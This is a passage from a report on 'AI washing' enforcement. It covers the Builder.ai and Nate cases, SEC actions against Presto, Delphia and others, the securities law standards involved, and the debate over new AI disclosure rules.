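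The evidence of exaggeration is strong for 2018 and 2019 and less clear after that. The question was still open in July 2025, when Rest of World asked in the headline of an article by Varsha Bansal whether Builder.ai was "even an AI company". The evidence of imitation is weak, which sets Builder.ai apart from the shopping app Nate. US prosecutors charged Nate's founder in 2025, alleging that people secretly completed purchases the company attributed to AI. The restated accounts make false revenue the best-supported allegation against Builder.ai, but no court is known to have ruled on it.

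TechSpot reported in June 2025 that federal prosecutors in New York had subpoenaed financial records and customer lists, and that the Securities and Exchange Commission was investigating whether the company had misrepresented its technology to investors. No charges over the company's AI claims or revenue appear to have become public by December 2026. Duggal also faced an older money-laundering investigation in India, which concerns an earlier business. Indian authorities named him as a suspect, but he said he was only a witness, according to Futurism's *Fallen Unicorn*.

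Duggal has since started another company, SeKondBrain. In Austin's friendly profile for Rolling Stone UK, *AI pioneer Sachin Dev Duggal is building a SeKond Brain*, he said of Builder.ai, "I built too much, too fast." He also said that "two versions of reality" had existed inside the company, with a gap between its leadership and what was happening in practice. He did not discuss the restated sales in the profile. Negi (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of Builder.ai*, attributed the collapse to hype, which may explain why investors backed the company but not why the lenders took the cash.

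Solon's term seems to have played little part in the coverage. TechSpot called the case "AI washing", and the blogger David Gerard told the New York Times that "fake A.I." had long been pervasive in Silicon Valley. Solon's author page at Fortune shows that she was reporting for Bloomberg by June 2025, but Purnell, Bergen and Sun wrote the March exclusive there. Her job is not evidence that she worked on Bloomberg's August feature or that her 2018 article influenced it.

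## How regulators and prosecutors pursued inflated AI claims, 2023 to 2026

Under US law, a company can face legal action for misleading people about its product, and the law that applies depends on whom it misleads. Using hidden workers is not in itself an offence, so Builder.ai could legally have used as many developers as it liked.

### What the law punishes

Securities law prohibits materially false or misleading statements to investors, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating AI Washing*, and it covers private start-ups that sell shares as well as listed companies. In *Regulating AI Deception in Financial Markets*, Velikodny (2026) explains that a fact is material under the Supreme Court's test if a reasonable investor would probably think it significantly changed the "total mix" of available information. Omitting a fact can also break the law if the omission makes the rest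 of the statement misleading.

The penalty depends heavily on the speaker's state of mind. Carelessness is enough to violate Section 17(a)(2) of the Securities Act, which covers people who obtain money through false statements when selling securities. Rule 10b-5, a broader antifraud rule, requires the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to show that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Criminal prosecutors must prove wilful fraud beyond reasonable doubt.

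Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive claims that are likely to affect a reasonable customer's choices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) does not have to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone.

Vague praise, which lawyers call puffery, usually violates neither law, because courts generally assume that reasonable people do not rely on a boast that nobody can check. *SEC and DOJ Warm Up to Enforcement over AI Washing* (Leiva, Kernisky and Magee, 2025) reports that Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, said that it worked "like magic". That phrase alone would probably count as puffery. But he also allegedly told an investor that the app succeeded 93% to 97% of the time, which a court can check against the company's records.

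### Cases without hidden workers

The SEC started with financial firms. In 2023 its staff wrote to several of them to question vague claims about "proprietary AI trading models", according to Velikodny. Its first AI-washing penalties followed in March 2024, against two investment advisers. Delphia had said it used AI to "predict which companies and trends are about to make it big". It had also told clients that their own data gave its AI an advantage in investing, but admitted during an SEC examination that it had not developed this capability. Global Predictions had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". The SEC found the claims false and misleading. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000, without admitting or denying the findings, according to *The First Real Test*, a review of these cases by the law firm Quinn Emanuel.

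In June 2024 the SEC charged the founder of Joonko, a start-up that sold AI hiring software. The agency mainly alleged that the founder had invented customers and inflated revenue, and it called the case "old school fraud using new school buzzwords". The case therefore has more in common with the dispute over Builder.ai's revenue than with pseudo-AI.

The case of Kubient, an advertising technology company, is closer to ordinary AI washing. Kubient sold software called KAI that was meant to detect fake views of online adverts. Its stock market flotation documents said that KAI had prevented about 300% more fraud than competing products, but the SEC alleged that the company had analysed no actual data. Its former chief executive pleaded guilty in a parallel criminal case and was sentenced to a year and a day in prison. Prosecutors described the crime as an accounting fraud, so the conviction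 is weak evidence of how a jury would treat a false claim about AI.

The FTC's case against DoNotPay concerned claims the company made to customers. DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer", and the FTC alleged that it had never tested whether the chatbot's work matched a human lawyer's. In September 2024, DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. The FTC questioned whether the software was good enough, but did not allege that lawyers were secretly doing its work.

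### Presto's drive-through orders

The SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025) is the clearest official finding so far about hidden labour behind an AI product. The company sold Presto Voice, a system that took orders at fast-food drive-throughs. In five filings between October 2022 and May 2023, it said that the product eliminated "human order taking".

Presto introduced the first version of its own technology in September 2022, and it could not take an order without a person. Software turned the driver's speech into text, which an agent in the Philippines, India or elsewhere read on a screen. The agent entered the order, and the system read a confirmation back to the driver. In June 2023 Presto began testing a later version that could complete some orders alone, but agents still entered about 70% of orders.

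Presto also told investors that Presto Voice had a "non-intervention" rate above 95%, but this counted only interventions by restaurant staff. If staff stepped in on 50 of 1,000 orders taken by the first version, Presto could report a rate of 95% even though agents abroad had entered every order. One executive warned colleagues in January 2023 that the company was advertising this figure "without disclosing AI is doing NONE of the work". Even by Presto's narrow definition, the average across restaurants using its own technology was 85% in December 2023.

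Presto began to correct its statements only after it learned of the SEC's investigation. In November 2023 it said that more than 70% of orders needed an agent. A month later it explained that this figure applied to the few restaurants testing the newer version, and that agents handled every order at most of the others. The sociologist Antonio Casilli, who co-wrote the study of trainers, verifiers and imitators, cited the 70% figure in a blog post on Presto and blamed many of the failures on software designed to push larger orders. According to the SEC, however, the first version depended on people because Presto designed it that way.

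Presto's filings were also misleading about who owned the AI, a separate issue from whether people were helping it. Presto described the system as "our technology", but until September 2022 every unit it had installed ran on technology from another company, Hi Auto.

The SEC found that Presto had been negligent and ordered it not to violate the law again, but did not fine it, taking into account the company's finances, cooperation and corrections. Nasdaq had suspended trading in Presto's shares the previous August. Presto neither admitted nor denied the findings, and no court tested them.

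The SEC cited a stock analyst to show that the statements were material. The analyst had not known how many orders involved people until the November filing, and would have considered this important when rating the shares. The SEC's order does not decide whether Presto deceived drive-through customers. Unless someone had told these customers that a person was involved, the human agents who entered their orders were imitating AI.

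### Nate

Nate is the closest match to pseudo-AI among the enforcement cases, but all the government's claims about it remain allegations. Saniger founded the company in 2018. Nate promised that its app would let a shopper buy a pair of trainers from any website with one tap, while AI chose the size, filled in the address and payment details, and confirmed the order. Pitch materials described Nate as "able to transact online without human intervention", according to *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York.

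Prosecutors allege that the automation rate was effectively zero. Hundreds of contractors in a call centre in the Philippines, whom Nate called "purchasing assistants", made the purchases by hand. Quinn Emanuel adds that a centre in Romania later supported these contractors. Saniger had bought AI technology from another company and hired data scientists to develop it, but it could never complete purchases consistently.

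The SEC's *Complaint* (2025) gives the fullest account of what investors heard. In February 2020 an employee of one investment fund asked Saniger what the app's "failure rate today" was, meaning how often a person had to step in. He replied that success ranged from 93% to 97%, and was above 99% for the company's target customers and the sites they used most. That fund and another each invested $4 million within about five weeks. According to the SEC, people were completing virtually every order at the time.

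Saniger limited his answer to "the automation piece only" and assumed a group of users who represented the entire world. His lawyers might argue that he was estimating what the software could do, rather than reporting what it had done. But the investor had asked how often people were stepping in at the time, and would hardly have expected the answer to leave out almost all the orders people handled.

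Nate then raised about $34 million in a second round that closed in June 2021. On 11 June an employee confirmed in a message to Saniger that the automation rate was "essentially zero". Saniger also sold $3 million of his own shares to an investor that month. The SEC puts the total raised at more than $42 million, while prosecutors say more than $40 million.

Much of the evidence concerns secrecy. Saniger allegedly restricted access to an internal dashboard showing Nate's automation rate and told employees the figures were a trade secret. The SEC says he made engineers stand by during demonstrations to complete investors' test purchases. He also allegedly gave them a "VIP" list of potential investors' email addresses so that staff could process those people's later orders promptly. If prosecutors prove this, he will find it hard to argue that he was simply too optimistic about the software.

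The allegations change somewhat from the autumn of 2021, when Nate began using bots, simple programs set up to follow fixed steps on particular websites. The bots completed a significant share of purchases, raising the automation rate from close to zero. But Saniger had promised investors something more advanced than bots, which an earlier pitch deck described as crashing whenever a shop added a product. From then on, the alleged deception was partly ordinary AI washing, since investors were still hearing about AI while simpler software handled some purchases and people handled others.

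The Information questioned Nate's use of AI in June 2022. The company then failed to raise a third funding round and closed in January 2023. Investors lost nearly everything they had put in.

In April 2025 prosecutors charged Saniger with securities fraud and wire fraud, each of which carries a maximum sentence of 20 years. The SEC sued him the same day, seeking penalties, the return of his gains and a ban on running public companies. Both cases were slow to start because he lived in Spain. He waived extradition and pleaded not guilty in December 2025, and the court released him on a $250,000 bond that allows him to live in Spain, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025). In the criminal case, pretrial motions were due in September 2026 and a conference was set for 5 November. The SEC eventually served him with its complaint, and the first conference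 in that case was scheduled for June. Neither case is known to have reached a verdict or settlement by early December 2026.

The government treated Saniger much more harshly than Presto, although people abroad allegedly did most of the work in both cases. The main reason is probably that the alleged staged demonstrations and Saniger's sale of his own shares suggest deliberate fraud, whereas the SEC accused Presto only of negligence. White & Case's *Evolution of AI washing enforcement* attributes the difference to prosecutors' growing confidence in bringing AI cases. That may have contributed, but prosecutors had already charged Kubient's former chief executive seven months before Saniger.

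None of the official documents on these two cases uses the term "pseudo-AI" or mentions Solon. These documents include the SEC's order on Presto, its complaint against Saniger, its summary of that complaint (*Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger*, 2025) and the prosecutors' announcement. The announcement comes close to her idea when it describes workers "mimicking what users believed was being done by automation". But the victims in the charges are investors, and neither case is about privacy, the issue on which the IAPP had in 2018 expected enforcement.

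### From whether the AI exists to how well it works

Investors have also sued, filing 7 AI-related securities class actions in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 16 in 2025, according to Cornerstone Research figures that Quinn Emanuel quotes. These totals cover AI-related suits in general, not only those alleging AI-washing. Weiner (2026), in *Inflated AI claims are under fire*, uses a separate count of 51 suits over five years and says that a significant majority alleged exaggeration.

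Weiner, who heads a law firm's securities litigation practice, argues that in many disputes investors now question whether a company's AI improves profits or gives it an advantage over competitors, rather than whether the company has any AI. For example, a short seller accused Innodata, a data engineering company, in early 2024 of exaggerating the role of AI in its business. Innodata's share price fell 30% and investors sued, although Weiner considers the company clearly part of the AI industry.

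Such claims are harder to prove false. Prosecutors can check Nate's alleged 93% against its order records, but a statement that AI will transform a company's profits is partly a prediction and may be close to puffery. A company can also defend itself more easily if its software works reasonably well. Cases of the older kind continue, however. Saniger's alleged conduct dates from 2019 to 2022, and a trial may still be some way off.

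The SEC remains interested in both kinds of claim. David Woodcock, its head of enforcement, told Reuters in October 2026, "Our principal concern is that people are making accurate disclosures about material information." EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* notes that Reuters did not identify any company under examination. Woodcock was describing existing law rather than a new standard, and his remarks do not indicate how many cases the agency will bring.

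### The dispute over new disclosure rules

The SEC has no specific rule on how companies must describe their AI. In June 2024 its staff said that existing requirements could cover the subject and that companies needed a reasonable basis for claims about AI's prospects. In December 2025 the agency's Investor Advisory Committee recommended going further by having companies define what they mean by AI, explain how their boards oversee it, and report its material effects on their operations and customers. The SEC does not have to follow the committee's advice.

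Researchers who want companies to disclose more about AI point to gaps in what they disclose now. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues examined more than 30,000 annual filings and found that the share mentioning AI risks rose from 4% in 2020 to 43% in 2024, but most gave no detailed plan for dealing with them. Strauss and colleagues, whose study The Regulatory Review also summarises, found that about two thirds of AI disclosures emphasised benefits and left out significant risks. They proposed SEC guidance on which AI risks are material, mandatory reporting of AI incidents, a section on AI governance in annual filings, and active enforcement against AI washing.

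Opponents of new requirements argue that AI changes too quickly for companies to describe it precisely, and that mandatory disclosure could discourage innovation. They have a point, since an automation rate can change with every software update. But Presto could have told investors that people entered every order and still kept the workings of its software private. The work of Chen Wang, a legal scholar at Berkeley, is sometimes relevant to the opponents' case, but she does not oppose disclosure. She objects to a different SEC proposal, which would have made financial firms eliminate or neutralise conflicts of interest created by their AI, and prefers transparency, investor choice and targeted enforcement.

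Velikodny wants the SEC to go much further, treating every unsubstantiated claim about AI as automatically material and requiring records that let auditors check how algorithms work. Automatic materiality would make cases easier to win because the SEC would no longer have to show that a claim mattered to investors, but a careless remark about a minor feature could then count as much as Presto's claim about its main product. In the Presto case, the SEC used the analyst's evidence to show that the missing information mattered, rather than assuming that it did.

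More detailed annual filings would probably have helped Presto's investors, because Presto was a public company with no established process for checking what it reported. Nate was a private start-up that did not file annual reports, so this would not have helped its investors, who had to ask the company directly. The one who asked how often people stepped in allegedly got a false answer.
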